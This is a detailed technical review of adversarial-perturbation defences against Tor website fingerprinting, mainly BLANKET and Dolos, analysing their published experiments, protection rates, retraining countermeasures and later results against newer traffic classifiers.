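An attacker can change each pixel of an image separately, but has fewer options with live traffic, because the real packets have to arrive and every added packet moves the later ones. *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2021) describes BLANKET, a system that works within these limits to apply blind perturbations to live Tor traffic. The researchers tested the perturbations on website fingerprinting and generated 5,000 of them to show that they vary, so their experiments bear on both of this report's questions.

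### What BLANKET can change in a connection

BLANKET is a pluggable transport, an add-on that changes how traffic looks between a Tor user and the first relay, called a bridge. The user and the bridge must both run it. At the start of a session, the user's software and the bridge agree on the perturbation. The user's software then inserts dummy packets into the outgoing traffic, the bridge inserts them into the incoming traffic, and each side discards the dummies it receives. An eavesdropper between them records every packet but can't tell the dummies from the real ones, because all packets are encrypted.

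BLANKET can also delay real packets or pad them to a larger size. It cannot drop a packet without breaking the page, and it cannot turn an outgoing packet into an incoming one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that defences cannot change packet direction. The Deep Fingerprinting classifier takes only packet directions as input, so BLANKET can disturb it only by inserting dummy packets.

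A single insertion can change much of the input. Suppose that a classifier reads only five packets and that the trace begins

+1, −1, −1, +1, −1

Inserting +1 in third place gives

+1, −1, +1, −1, +1

One dummy packet has changed three of the five entries and pushed the last real packet out of the classifier's input. Deep Fingerprinting takes only the first 5,000 packets as input, so 1,000 dummy packets can push out 1,000 real ones.

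Nasr and colleagues trained a generator G(z), similar to those used for images. For packet directions, G(z) contains one number for each position in the trace. The sizes of these numbers determine where the dummy packets go, and their signs determine the packets' directions. To insert them, the sender only has to count the packets that have already passed.

In the untargeted version, training searches for the generator that maximises

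E_z [ Σ_x loss( f(M(x, G(z))), f(x) ) ]

Here x is a sample trace, f is the classifier and E_z is the average over the generator's random inputs z. M, the "remapping function", applies the perturbation in a way that real traffic allows. It shifts later packets along when packets are inserted, and keeps added delays within a set limit. The loss is high when the altered trace no longer gets the label the classifier gave the original. An optional term makes the added delays resemble the natural variation in network delay, so they don't stand out.

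### Fixed and open sources and destinations

Nasr and colleagues define four settings by two choices. The source is the website whose visits the perturbation has to disguise, and the destination is the wrong label that the classifier should give. The attacker can fix each of them in advance or leave it open:

- With both open, one perturbation has to make the classifier mislabel visits to any site, and any wrong label will do.
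- With only the source fixed, the perturbation has to disguise visits to one site, again under any wrong label.
- With only the destination fixed, it has to make visits to all sites look like visits to one chosen site.
- With both fixed, it has to make visits to one chosen site look like visits to another.

For Deep Fingerprinting, they used 95 popular websites with 1,000 visits to each. Their copy of the classifier labelled 92% of unaltered traces correctly. The table gives success rates on test traces. Where the attacker chooses a specific site or label, it gives a range from the hardest choice to the easiest.

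| Dummy packets | Bandwidth overhead | Both open | Source fixed | Destination fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 0–100% | 0.1–31.9% | 0–100% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 49.6% | 0–100% | 13.2–77.6% | 0–100% |
| 500 | 11.1% | 91.8% | 4.0–100% | 47.8–97.1% | 0.1–100% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 95.7% | 29.0–100% | 67.0–100% | 4.4–100% |
| 2,000 | 66.7% | 97.7% | 94.7–100% | 89.4–100% | 35.4–100% |

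The paper gives the overhead for 20 dummy packets as 0.04%, which looks like a mistake. The other four figures equal the number of dummy packets divided by the number of real packets among the first 5,000. The same calculation for 20 dummy packets gives 20/4,980, or 0.4%.

The results with both choices open strengthen the first claim, because each perturbation has to work on visits to any of 95 sites, whereas Shan and colleagues compute each patch for a single website. The classifier mislabelled 24.2% of test traces with 20 dummy packets and 91.8% with 500. Its normal error rate is about 8%, so 20 packets add only about 16 points.

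The effect of a small perturbation varies greatly between classifiers. Var-CNN, a fingerprinting network that can use packet timing as well as direction, was 93% accurate on unaltered traces. When it used only directions, 20 dummy packets raised its error rate to 76.1%, and 1,000 raised it to 98.2%. When the perturbation changed only the timing, delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds caused errors on 96.0% of traces, or 89.2% if the delays had to resemble natural variation.

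All these figures assume that the user has the eavesdropper's classifier. To test transfer, Nasr and colleagues fitted perturbations to Deep Fingerprinting and tried them on a convolutional network with a different design. They considered only traces that both networks labelled correctly before the change. For every 100 of these that Deep Fingerprinting then mislabelled, the second network mislabelled 31 with 100 dummy packets, 86 with 500 and 97 with 1,000. Combined with the rates in the table, this suggests that the perturbations fool the second network roughly 15%, 80% and 90% of the time. They therefore transfer well once the overhead reaches about 11%, although both networks were trained on the same collection of traces.

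The direction results are identical to those in the 2020 preprint by Nasr and colleagues, which doesn't mention BLANKET. These results presumably come from inserting packets into recorded traces, so they don't show whether the user and the bridge can place dummy packets precisely on a busy network.

The classifiers in these tests had also trained only on unaltered traffic, and any heavy padding may confuse such a classifier. Nasr and colleagues report that WTF-PAD, an older defence that adds dummy packets without an adversarial search, cut Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy to 3% at 64% overhead. When Shan and colleagues tested WTF-PAD against a copy of that classifier trained on padded traces, it gave only 10% protection. The difference in training is the most likely reason for the gap. BLANKET needs much less padding than WTF-PAD, but the success rates in the table may be just as fragile once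 the eavesdropper prepares for it.

### Pairs of sites on which the search failed

The wide ranges in the table count against the claim that patches are available for "any" targeted task. With 25% overhead, a perturbation aimed at the easiest label made the classifier assign every test trace to it, but the success rate for the hardest label was 67.0%. For the hardest of the 8,930 source-destination pairs among the 95 sites, the perturbation worked on only 4.4% of traces.

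Adding more dummy packets helped only partly. At 67% overhead, a different pair had the worst rate, 35.4%. Var-CNN's hardest pairs had rates of 20% and 30% at the same two overheads. All of Var-CNN's rates for hardest pairs are multiples of ten, so there were probably only about ten test traces per site, which makes those figures rough.

These results had been public for a year, in a preprint that Shan and colleagues cite, when they made their claim about unlimited patches. If a patch has to work on at least half of the traces to count, the experiment did reach a limit for the hardest pair, where the search found no patch even at 67% overhead.

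However, the limit may come from the search rather than the classifier. Forcing a chosen label should be harder than causing any error, because every trace from another site that gets the chosen label is also an error. Yet with 100 dummy packets, the perturbation aimed at the easiest label made the classifier assign that label to 77.6% of traces, while the untargeted one caused errors on only 49.6%. Only about 1% of the traces came from the target site, so the targeted perturbation caused errors on at least 76.5%. It beat the untargeted one at all five overheads, so the untargeted search evidently missed much better perturbations.

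The search also missed effective perturbations for single sites. At 25% overhead, a perturbation made for the hardest site disguised only 29.0% of visits to it. But the perturbations aimed at the easiest labels sent practically every trace in the test set to those labels, including that site's traces (several labels apparently tied at 100%). A better search would therefore have protected the hardest site completely.

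There is no such argument for the pair with a 4.4% rate. A perturbation that sends two-thirds of all traces to some label could still fail on every trace from one site. A different search might do better on that pair, but nobody has shown that a good perturbation for it exists.

This matters less to a Tor user than to someone who needs a specific wrong label. The user only wants to avoid the correct label, and can choose a wrong one that is easy to produce. It is therefore useful for the user to know how many different perturbations produce such a label.

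### 5,000 perturbations from one generator

Nasr and colleagues generated the 5,000 perturbations to show that a classifier's owner could not defend it by identifying a few and training against them. They stopped at 5,000 only because their graphics processor ran out of memory.

This collection is much larger than the 375 patches against YOLOv7, but the two counts measure different things. Each of the 375 patches came from a separate search that could have failed. A trained generator produces another perturbation for every new list of random numbers, so it was bound to reach 5,000.

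The published measurements of blind perturbations' variety and effect come from work on flow correlation, not website fingerprinting. In flow correlation, an eavesdropper records traffic entering and leaving the Tor network and tries to match the flows that belong to the same connection. A neural network called DeepCorr compares the packet timing and sizes of two flows and labels the pair as matching or not. BLANKET is designed to stop DeepCorr from recognising matching pairs.

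This test is more relevant to the second claim in one respect because it has only two labels. A matching pair has just one possible wrong label, so the generator can't produce variety by targeting different labels, as generators for images could. But the task is much easier than imitating a chosen website, since the perturbation only has to make two matching flows look less alike.

Random delays can also lower the recognition rate. In one comparison, DeepCorr recognised 88% of matching pairs without added delays, 78% with random delays that had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and 68% with optimised delays of the same size. Random delays therefore caused half as large a drop as optimised ones, and there are many different random delays. This makes a large collection of perturbations that all do some damage less surprising here than it would be in a task where random changes do nothing.

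The effect of the optimised delays is also less certain than the direction results. In the 2020 preprint, Nasr and colleagues reported that delays with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds reduced the share of recognised pairs from 96% to 40%, but in the 2021 paper the same delays reduced it from 95% to 55%.

To show that the 5,000 perturbations differ, Nasr and colleagues published a histogram of the Euclidean distances between them, which run from about 200 to 1,000. They don't give the length (Euclidean norm) of a typical perturbation, so it is hard to tell whether these distances are large. Two unrelated perturbations of equal length would be about 1.4 times that length apart, while near-copies would be a small fraction of it apart.

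It is also unclear which distances the histogram contains. The 5,000 perturbations form about 12.5 million pairs, but the tallest bars stand for only a few hundred distances each, so most of the pairs must be missing. If all 12.5 million pairs had been compared and none were near-duplicates, the birthday test would show with 95% confidence that there are at least about 4.2 million possible perturbations, assuming they are equally likely. If the histogram only compares each perturbation with a single reference, that lower bound falls to about 1,700.

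The generator's design also limits how varied the perturbations can be. Its single hidden layer has 500 units, so if its output layer is linear, as is usual, its outputs lie in a flat space of at most 500 dimensions before the traffic constraints apply. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar 100-dimensional subspace for images. The perturbations may vary far less than this limit allows, because nothing in the training objective prevents mode collapse.

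A second histogram shows how the perturbations affected DeepCorr. Without them, it recognised between 79% and 95% of matching pairs, depending on how strictly the researchers limited false matches. It recognised about 42% with the strongest perturbation and about 62% with the weakest. Nearly every perturbation therefore seems to have made DeepCorr substantially less effective, although users who drew one at random could get noticeably different levels of protection.

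The distances between the perturbations and the damage they do to the classifier together support the weakest version of the second claim, that a generator can keep producing different perturbations that work. They don't show whether the others would still fool a classifier that had learned to resist some of the 5,000.

### Training the classifier on generated perturbations

Nasr and colleagues came closer to answering that with their own countermeasure, a form of adversarial training. In each round, the classifier's owner trains it once on the available traces, generates new perturbations against it, and adds the altered traces, with their correct labels, to the training data. The perturbations cover all four settings because the owner knows how the user makes perturbations but not which source or destination the user has chosen.

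The comparison method is adapted from a standard one in image classification. It reverses the directions of randomly chosen packets in the training traces instead of using generated perturbations. The table gives Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy on altered traffic.

| Dummy packets | No countermeasure | Training with random reversals | Training with generated perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 84% | 84% |
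| 100 | 28% | 48% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 19% | 24% |

Training on generated perturbations raised accuracy by 24 points with 20 dummy packets, 32 points with 100 and 16 points with 500. As in the experiment by Pérolat and colleagues, the classifier evidently learned to at least partly resist many perturbations of different forms at once.

The comparison with random reversals weakens this conclusion. With 20 dummy packets, random reversals worked exactly as well, so the classifier needed only a general tolerance for noise, not anything specific to the generator. Random reversals account for 20 of the 32 points with 100 packets and 11 of the 16 points with 500. The remaining 12 and 5 points are better evidence that the generated perturbations have something in common.

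The accuracy figures without a countermeasure also disagree with the main results. The main results give an untargeted success rate of 24.2% with 20 dummy packets, which implies an accuracy of about 76%, but the figure reported here is 60%. With 100 packets, the success rate of 49.6% implies about 50%, but the reported figure is 28%. Only the figure for 500 packets matches. The setting may have been different here, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Measured from 76% and 50%, the countermeasure's gains would be only 8 and 10 points.

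The countermeasure, training on generated perturbations, helped less in flow correlation, the task for which the variety of the perturbations was measured. Before any perturbation, DeepCorr recognised 79% of matching pairs. Delays with standard deviations of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds cut this to 63%, 21% and 13%, and the training raised it to 74%, 32% and 23%. Two other countermeasures from image classification did little for either classifier and sometimes made things worse. The training that worked best took orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

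Shan and colleagues later quoted the 24% accuracy with 500 dummy packets as a protection rate of 76%, when comparing it with their own patches, which they tested on a different classifier and set of traces. Both figures depend on which perturbations the retrained classifier faced, which the 2021 paper leaves unclear. If the researchers fitted a new generator to the retrained classifier, the new perturbations exploited weaknesses that the training had not covered, which would be some evidence that many such perturbations exist. If they used the original generator, the classifier learned little from its training.

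Other experiments make the new generator the more likely explanation. Hayes and Danezis's image classifiers learned to resist almost all of one generator's output. In *SoK*, Mathews, Holland and colleagues trained a fingerprinting classifier on the output of the same generator the user relied on. The classifier reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 95.1% on undefended traffic. A Tor user could not fit a new generator to the eavesdropper's retrained classifier, so they would probably get less than the 76% protection.

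## Dolos: pre-computed patches chosen by a user's secret

An eavesdropper who can run the defender's software can make similar perturbations and train a classifier on them. In February 2021, Shan and colleagues proposed Dolos, which tries to prevent this. Each patch depends on a secret stored on the user's device, so an eavesdropper who has the whole program but runs it with another secret gets different patches for the same website.

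### From a secret to a patch

Dolos makes each patch for one user's visits to one website, W. In place of the eavesdropper's unknown classifier, Dolos uses a neural network of its own, trained to recognise websites. The middle layers of such a network turn a trace into a list of numbers, called its features, and visits to the same website tend to have similar features. Dolos picks a second website, T, and searches for a sequence of dummy packets that moves the features of visits to W towards those of visits to T:

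p* = argmin over p of E[ ‖Φ(apply(p, x, s)) − Φ(x′)‖ ]

Here x is a sample visit to W, x′ is an unaltered visit to T, s is a schedule of positions for the dummy packets, and Φ gives the features of a trace. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, and a bandwidth limit caps the length of the patch. E is again an average, here over visits and schedules.

The secret determines the target T and the length of the patch. Dolos starts from 400,000 candidate websites, keeps those whose features are far from W's, and uses the secret to seed a random choice among them. The length is chosen at random from the ten percentage points below the limit, so with a limit of 30% the patch adds between 20% and 30% to the original packets. The secret is a scrambled combination of the user's private key and a value that changes over time, so the user can get a new target and patch by updating the secret.

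Dolos also varies the patch from one visit to the next. It breaks the patch into short blocks, inserts each block at a random point within its own stretch of the trace, and reverses the direction of a random fifth of the dummy packets. Before the page loads, the user's computer sends the resulting patch to a Tor bridge over an encrypted channel. The computer and the bridge then send each other dummy packets on schedule.

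The patch is trace-agnostic only among visits to one website, so the user's software needs the destination to fetch the right patch. A browser has this information, but a relay in the middle of the Tor network does not. The software also needs sample visits to the website, so a first visit would have no patch ready unless someone had already recorded that site. Computing a patch took Shan and colleagues 19 seconds on a graphics processor and 43 seconds on an ordinary processor.

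### Protection on new visits

Shan and colleagues tested Dolos on two collections of Tor traces, one covering 95 websites and the other 900. They held out about 10,000 traces from the first and 257,000 from the second for testing. The eavesdropper used either Deep Fingerprinting or Var-CNN, the two classifiers also used to test BLANKET.

In these tests the eavesdropper prepares for the defence by downloading Dolos, running it on their own traces with their own secret, and training a classifier on the altered traces with the correct labels. These tests are stricter than the main BLANKET tests, in which the classifier trained only on unaltered traffic.

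The table gives protection rates at 30% bandwidth overhead. The rows show the network and traces that Dolos used to make the patches, and the columns show those that the eavesdropper used.

| Used by Dolos | Deep Fingerprinting, 95 sites | Var-CNN, 95 sites | Deep Fingerprinting, 900 sites | Var-CNN, 900 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting, 95 sites | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
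| Var-CNN, 95 sites | 94.4% | 96.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting, 900 sites | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Var-CNN, 900 sites | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% |

When both sides used the same kind of network and the same traces, protection was between 96.8% and 98.4%, which Shan and colleagues summarise as 97% or higher. When the two sides differed, protection was at least 94.4%. It was between 95.9% and 97.3% when both the network and the traces differed, no worse than when only one did.

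These results support the first claim for its original purpose. The patches worked on visits that Dolos had not used to make them, and against a classifier trained on other patches. In most of the combinations, that classifier also had a different design or different training traces. The change of traces is moderate, because the two collections share some websites and both come from lists of popular sites.

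An eavesdropper guessing at random would be wrong 98.9% of the time with 95 websites and 99.9% of the time with 900. Dolos brings the classifier close to these error rates, but some information still leaks. With 900 websites and matching networks, the classifier was right on 1.6% to 2.0% of visits, which is roughly 14 to 18 times as often as chance but still of little use for identifying a single visit.

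The patches also worked on older classifiers that don't use neural networks, with protection between 95.8% and 98.9%. To help the patches transfer, Shan and colleagues had first trained Dolos's networks to resist patches. Without this step, the patches were less effective but still gave 91% to 97% protection against the two neural classifiers.

Shan and colleagues tested how long a patch keeps working as websites change, using a separate set of recordings that covers 200 of the 900 websites over six weeks. They computed the patches from the first day's traces and kept using them. The eavesdropper trained a new classifier on fresh altered traces after 3, 10, 14, 28 and 42 days. Protection stayed above 93% throughout, which suggests a user could keep a patch for at least several weeks.

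By contrast, Mockingbird's perturbations gave only 18% protection when reused on another visit to the same site. When Mockingbird computed a new perturbation for every trace, it gave 69% to 79% protection against the two neural classifiers, at more than 50% overhead. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from reuse.

### What the eavesdropper learns from another secret

The protection depends on what an eavesdropper can learn from patches made with a different secret. Suppose the eavesdropper's secret moves traces of site A towards target P and traces of site B towards target Q. A classifier trained on these traces learns to label traces resembling P as A and traces resembling Q as B. If the user's secret moves traces of A towards Q, the classifier will label them B, an error that its training made more likely.

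If this explanation is right, Dolos should become weaker when the two secrets lead to similar targets for the same site. Shan and colleagues tested this by choosing targets for the eavesdropper at increasing distances from the user's. Protection stayed above 96% as long as the eavesdropper's target was not among the 20 websites closest to the user's target, and weakened when it was.

Shan and colleagues put the probability of such a coincidence at about 20 in 400,000, or 0.005%. However, Dolos chooses only from distant websites, those in the "top 75th percentile" by distance, which could mean the farthest 100,000 candidates. With a pool of that size, the probability is at most 0.02%, which is still negligible for an eavesdropper who tries one secret.

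This experiment is among the best evidence that patches can be distinct in effect. A classifier trained on one patch for a site was still fooled by another patch for the same site, as long as the targets were far enough apart. The experiment also avoids a weakness of most of the retraining experiments on images, in which the second patch was fitted to the retrained classifier.

An eavesdropper can also train on many secrets. Shan and colleagues trained Var-CNN on traces altered with increasing numbers of secrets for each of the 900 websites. Protection gradually fell to a low of 87%, making this the most effective countermeasure they found. A footnote on the chance of matching secrets suggests that they used up to about 50 secrets. They excluded cases in which one of these matched the user's.

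With a single secret, the same combination of networks gave 97.3% protection, so training on many secrets raised the eavesdropper's accuracy from about 3% to 13%. Even with 50 secrets and a pool of 100,000 targets, there is at most a 1% chance that one of the eavesdropper's targets is among the 20 closest to the user's, so lucky matches can't explain the increase. The classifier must have learned something that carries over to patches with distant targets, which means the patches are only partly distinct in effect.

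At a protection rate of 87%, the eavesdropper is still wrong on nearly seven visits in eight. But that rate comes from the largest number of secrets tested, and there is no reason to assume protection can't fall further. A classifier trained on several hundred secrets might do better, or the attacker's gains might level off.

### What the 72,000 patches count

Shan and colleagues computed 80 patches for each of the 900 websites, 72,000 in all. This is the largest collection discussed so far, compared with 375 patches against YOLOv7 and 5,000 perturbations from BLANKET's generator. Each of the 72,000 patches came from a separate search, unlike the generator's outputs.

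Changing the secret also changes the target, so these patches do not show that a single targeted task has many patches. The 80 patches for each website have up to 80 different targets. With 100,000 candidate targets, the chance that any two of the 80 share one is only about 3%. Across the whole collection, the expected number of pairs that share both a website and a target is fewer than 30, so the collection rarely contains two patches for the same task.

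Dolos also doesn't require the classifier to output T. The 400,000 candidate websites come from a separate collection, and the classifiers have only 95 or 900 labels, so T usually isn't a possible output. The protection rate counts any wrong label as a success. Although Dolos uses a target to guide its search, the experiments measure untargeted misclassification, whereas the claim about unlimited patches was about targeted misclassification.

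Shan and colleagues also don't report a separate success rate for each of the 72,000 patches. They ran every protection experiment ten times with new secrets, which comes to 9,000 patches for each result on the larger collection. The protection rate varied by less than one percentage point between runs, but each run's rate is an average over hundreds of websites, which could hide a few useless patches.

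The design needs many targets that are far enough apart, rather than many patches for one target. The test of nearby targets allows a rough count of these. If someone picks a target, removes the 20 websites closest to it, and repeats this until none are left, a pool of 100,000 websites would supply at least 4,700 targets. This count assumes that the eavesdropper trains on one secret at a time, since the test with many secrets shows that the patches also have something in common. Even so, there seem to be thousands of usefully different patches for a single website.

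The number of patches is limited by the number of targets and lengths the secret chooses between, however long the secret is. The random reversals add more versions of each patch. If each block contains ten dummy packets and Dolos reverses two of them, each block has 45 versions. A patch of 1,500 packets has 150 blocks, so it has 45¹⁵⁰ versions, or about 10²⁴⁸. These are all "unique" in the weakest sense, but Dolos treats them as one patch and fits them to have the same effect.

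To test whether an eavesdropper could recognise a patch, Shan and colleagues also compared the 72,000 patches with 72,000 stretches of ordinary traffic of the same length. A clustering method sorted the sequences into two groups by their features, with 47% of the patches in one group and 53% in the other, no better than a random division. Deep Fingerprinting, trained to tell patches from ordinary traffic, reached 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With so many examples, an eight-point margin is unlikely to be luck, so the patches probably share some faintly recognisable feature.

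Shan and colleagues also estimated how much information each of thousands of measurements of a trace, such as the number of packets in a burst, leaks about the website. They measured this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying one of 900 equally likely websites takes about 9.8 bits. When they pooled traces altered with 80 secrets, no single hand-designed measurement revealed more than 1.7 bits, and adding more secrets made little difference.

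The analysis shows that 80 secrets are enough to estimate the distribution of each measurement separately, but later patches could still differ from the first 80. Similarly, a modest sample of people is enough to estimate the distribution of heights in a town, even though no two residents are identical. The differences between patches may lie in combinations of measurements, which could reveal more than any single measurement.

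### Finding a patch that repeats

Each new secret requires a new search, so a user would normally keep one patch for a while. An eavesdropper who records many visits to the same site could then look for recurring packet sequences and remove them before running the classifier.

Shan and colleagues tried this with 100 visits to each website. They assumed the eavesdropper knew the length of the blocks and the share of dummy packets that Dolos reverses. The table gives the success rate of this method and the protection rate against ordinary Var-CNN.

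| Dummy packets reversed on each visit | Success of the search for repeats | Protection against Var-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 20% | 5% | 96% |
| 30% | 0% | 92% |

Without reversals, an eavesdropper can find the patch because it repeats, even though its position changes. Reversing a fifth of the dummy packets defeats this search because the eavesdropper has to accept approximate matches, and many ordinary packet sequences then also count as repeats. By this looser standard, an average of 45% of a website's packet sequences appeared in all 100 visits. Removing them all also destroys the information the classifier relies on.

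The reversals slightly weaken the patch. Protection falls from 98% to 96% at the default setting and to 92% when Dolos reverses 30%. A completely fixed live patch would work best against the classifier but is easy to find. Shan and colleagues recommend adding deliberate noise to a fixed pattern, so the patch's success on new visits depends on how well it tolerates that noise.

The eavesdropper could also try to disrupt the patch by reversing random packets in the recorded traces, dropping some, or cutting off the end, and then training and testing on the result. With up to half of the packets affected, protection stayed between 95% and 97%. Dropping and reversing packets also made the classifier worse at recognising ordinary traces.

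In general adversarial training, the eavesdropper repeatedly computes patches against their own classifier and trains on them. This was less effective than training on the output of Dolos, and left protection at 96% after 20 passes through the data and 95% after 200. This suggests that the eavesdropper gains more from knowing how the user makes patches than from general resistance to patches.

An eavesdropper might instead try to avoid the features that Dolos disturbs. Shan and colleagues trained Var-CNN to use features as unrelated as possible to those of the network that makes the patches. The resulting classifier was only 8% accurate on ordinary traces, and they conclude that there may not be enough other features to identify a website. They stopped training after 20 passes, so longer training might have helped. If they are right, patches with different targets disturb much the same features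 in different ways, which would be consistent with training on many secrets having partly succeeded.

Finally, the eavesdropper could combine the evidence from several visits. In a test on 20 websites, Shan and colleagues listed the classifier's ten most likely labels for each of five visits and looked for the label that came up most often. The correct website was never the most frequent, and its best rank was fourth of 41. Dolos only tries to hide which site each group of traces belongs to, not to make different sites' traces indistinguishable, so the eavesdropper may still be able to tell that two visits went to the same website.

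### A bound for two websites

Shan and colleagues also adapt an earlier theorem about adversarial examples to argue that, with enough dummy packets, no classifier can reliably tell two websites apart.

A classifier must decide whether a trace comes from website W or website T, which are equally likely. The defender can move the features of any trace by up to a distance ε. We pair each trace from W with a trace from T. If the features of the two traces are less than 2ε apart, the defender can move both to the midpoint. The classifier then receives the same features for both and classifies at most one correctly. If they are at least 2ε apart, the classifier may get both right.

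Let C be the share of pairs that are at least 2ε apart, using the pairing that makes this share as small as possible. The classifier's success rate is then at most

C × 1 + (1 − C) × ½ = ½(1 + C)

If a fifth of the pairs are too far apart to bring together, the classifier can be right at most 60% of the time. If all the pairs are close enough, the limit is 50%, the same as random guessing.

To see whether real websites are close enough, Shan and colleagues measured the features of 500 pairs of websites. On average, the limit fell to 50% once the defender could move features by 2.5 units. Patches of a reasonable size always moved the features of real traces by more than that, both in tests of one source website with 100 targets and in tests of 20 source websites with one target.

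The theorem is a weaker guarantee for Dolos because it assumes that the defender can choose a different movement for every trace, so that each visit to W lands exactly on its partner. A Dolos user has to choose a patch before seeing the trace, and the patch is the same for all visits to a site, apart from random variation. The theorem limits how well a classifier can do against the best possible defender, but a classifier may do better against one who has to use a fixed patch.

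The measurements also give only the distance moved, not the direction. Bringing two traces together requires moving them in a particular direction, and inserting packets may not be able to move features in every direction. Dolos chooses targets far from W, which helps to confuse the classifier but makes it harder to bring the two sites' traces together.

The bound also assumes that both sides use the same fixed network to calculate features. If an eavesdropper trains a new network, the features change, and so do the distances between websites. The bound allows perturbations on both W and T and considers only two possible answers. Shan and colleagues note that their conclusions may not hold for every pair of websites. The bound helps explain why large patches can be so effective, but it has no bearing on how many patches exist, and the evidence that Dolos patches work comes from the tests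 on held-out traces.

### Two figures for BLANKET

Shan and colleagues, who know BLANKET from the 2020 preprint, describe its perturbations as vulnerable to adversarial training, but they give two very different figures. In their review of earlier defences and in their main comparison, they report that protection falls to 76%. In the passage that introduces the secret, they report that it falls from 92% to 16%.

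The tables by Nasr and colleagues suggest an explanation. Their results for Deep Fingerprinting, expressed as protection rates, show that training on generated perturbations reduced protection from 92% to 76% with 500 dummy packets, and from 40% to 16% with 20.

The fall "from 92% to 16%" therefore seems to compare a result with 500 dummy packets to one with 20. This is an inference from matching numbers. Shan and colleagues present the 16% as one of their own results, so they may have measured it separately. But they report that they couldn't obtain BLANKET's code, and both figures appear in the tables by Nasr and colleagues.

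If this reading is correct, retraining weakens the larger perturbations much less than the 16% implies. But a fall to 76% still triples the eavesdropper's accuracy, so the problem Dolos tries to solve remains.

The 76% is the fairer figure to compare with Dolos, but Shan and colleagues list it under Var-CNN and the collection with 900 websites. It comes from a table for Deep Fingerprinting, which Nasr and colleagues tested on 95 websites. Beside it, Shan and colleagues give 92% for Dolos against Var-CNN with 10% overhead, close to the 11% overhead of BLANKET's 500 packets. Dolos gave 87% against Deep Fingerprinting, so comparing results for the same classifier reduces the gap from 16 points to 11.

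The remaining gap is also hard to interpret. An eavesdropper choosing among 900 websites instead of 95 has more ways to be wrong. Dolos has the easier task, because each patch must disguise only one website. The two eavesdroppers also trained differently, one using Dolos with the wrong secret and the other using perturbations generated against their own classifier in every setting.

Dolos may well be better than BLANKET at the same overhead, particularly against an eavesdropper who retrains. Showing this would require running both on the same websites, with the same classifier and equally thorough training. Testing Dolos without its secret would also help separate the benefit of secrecy from the benefit of fitting a patch to one site.

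### Packet directions, replayed from recordings

Shan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their experiments consider only eavesdroppers who use packet directions, and that they had not tried Dolos on live traffic.

The first is important because some classifiers also use the time between packets. Dolos chooses the directions and positions of dummy packets but doesn't choose their timing to mislead a classifier. The gaps between real packets may still identify the website, and unusual gaps might help an eavesdropper pick out the dummy packets. Shan and colleagues believed they could extend Dolos to cover timing, but they didn't test this in their experiments. Cui and colleagues note in their survey that timing is particularly hard to disguise because it depends on the user, the network and the server's responses.

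The second limitation is that Shan and colleagues measured every protection rate by inserting patches into traces that other researchers had recorded in 2016 and 2017. As with BLANKET's direction results, we therefore don't know how precisely the user's computer and the bridge could place dummy packets on a busy network. If a dummy packet arrives a few places late, the eavesdropper records a somewhat different patch. The random positions and reversals give Dolos some tolerance for such errors, but only a live test would show whether it is enough.

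The experiments also assume that every visit goes to one of the 95 or 900 websites on the eavesdropper's list. Shan and colleagues argue that this favours the eavesdropper, who would otherwise also have to recognise visits to sites that aren't on the list. More broadly, Dolos has been tested on only a few collections of recordings. Cui and colleagues make the same criticism of website fingerprinting defences in general, which are usually tested on particular datasets under particular network conditions.

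## Later tests on network traffic, 2022 to 2026

BLANKET and Dolos were tested against classifiers that relied mainly on the order of outgoing and incoming packets. An eavesdropper can choose a different way to represent the same trace after the user has settled on a pattern. Since 2022, researchers have built classifiers that represent traffic in new ways and trained them for longer on defended traces. Both changes weakened defences that had looked strong, but retraining alone was enough to defeat BLANKET.

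### Counting packets in time slots

*Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced a classifier called Robust Fingerprinting. It divides the first 80 seconds of a page load into slots of 44 milliseconds and counts the outgoing and incoming packets in each slot. The counts form a table with two rows and about 1,800 columns, which a convolutional network classifies much as it would an image.

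In the five-packet trace used earlier to explain BLANKET, inserting one outgoing packet changed three of the five entries. If all the packets fall within one slot, the original counts are 2 outgoing and 3 incoming, and the insertion only raises the outgoing count to 3. The dummy packet's position within the slot makes no difference, so a pattern that depends on the exact order of packets loses much of its effect.

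Padding still raises the counts. Shen and colleagues measured the distance between original and altered traces of 95 websites. As they added more dummy packets, the distance hardly changed for the counts, and at high overheads it was much smaller for the counts than for packet directions. Delays changed the counts more, because a delayed packet can fall in a later slot. The counts were the most stable description only while delays added less than about 15% to the loading time.

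The new description also has weaknesses. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on the faster visits to each website and tested them on the slowest tenth. On undefended traffic, Robust Fingerprinting was 81.6% accurate, compared with 86.5% for Deep Fingerprinting, which ignores timing. Robust Fingerprinting also uses at most 5,000 packets, so heavy padding can still push real packets out of its input. Removing that limit made it more accurate.

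### BLANKET after retraining

In the main tests by Shen and colleagues, the eavesdropper knows the user's defence and its settings, and trains on correctly labelled examples. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on held-out traces from 95 websites. Tik-Tok is a version of Deep Fingerprinting that also uses packet times. The FRONT defence adds dummy packets at random, mostly near the start of a page load, without searching for a pattern that fools a classifier.

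| Classifier | No defence | BLANKET, dummy packets | BLANKET, dummy packets and delays | FRONT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 98.4% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 76.9% |
| Tik-Tok | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 84.8% |
| Var-CNN | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 79.2% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 93.3% |

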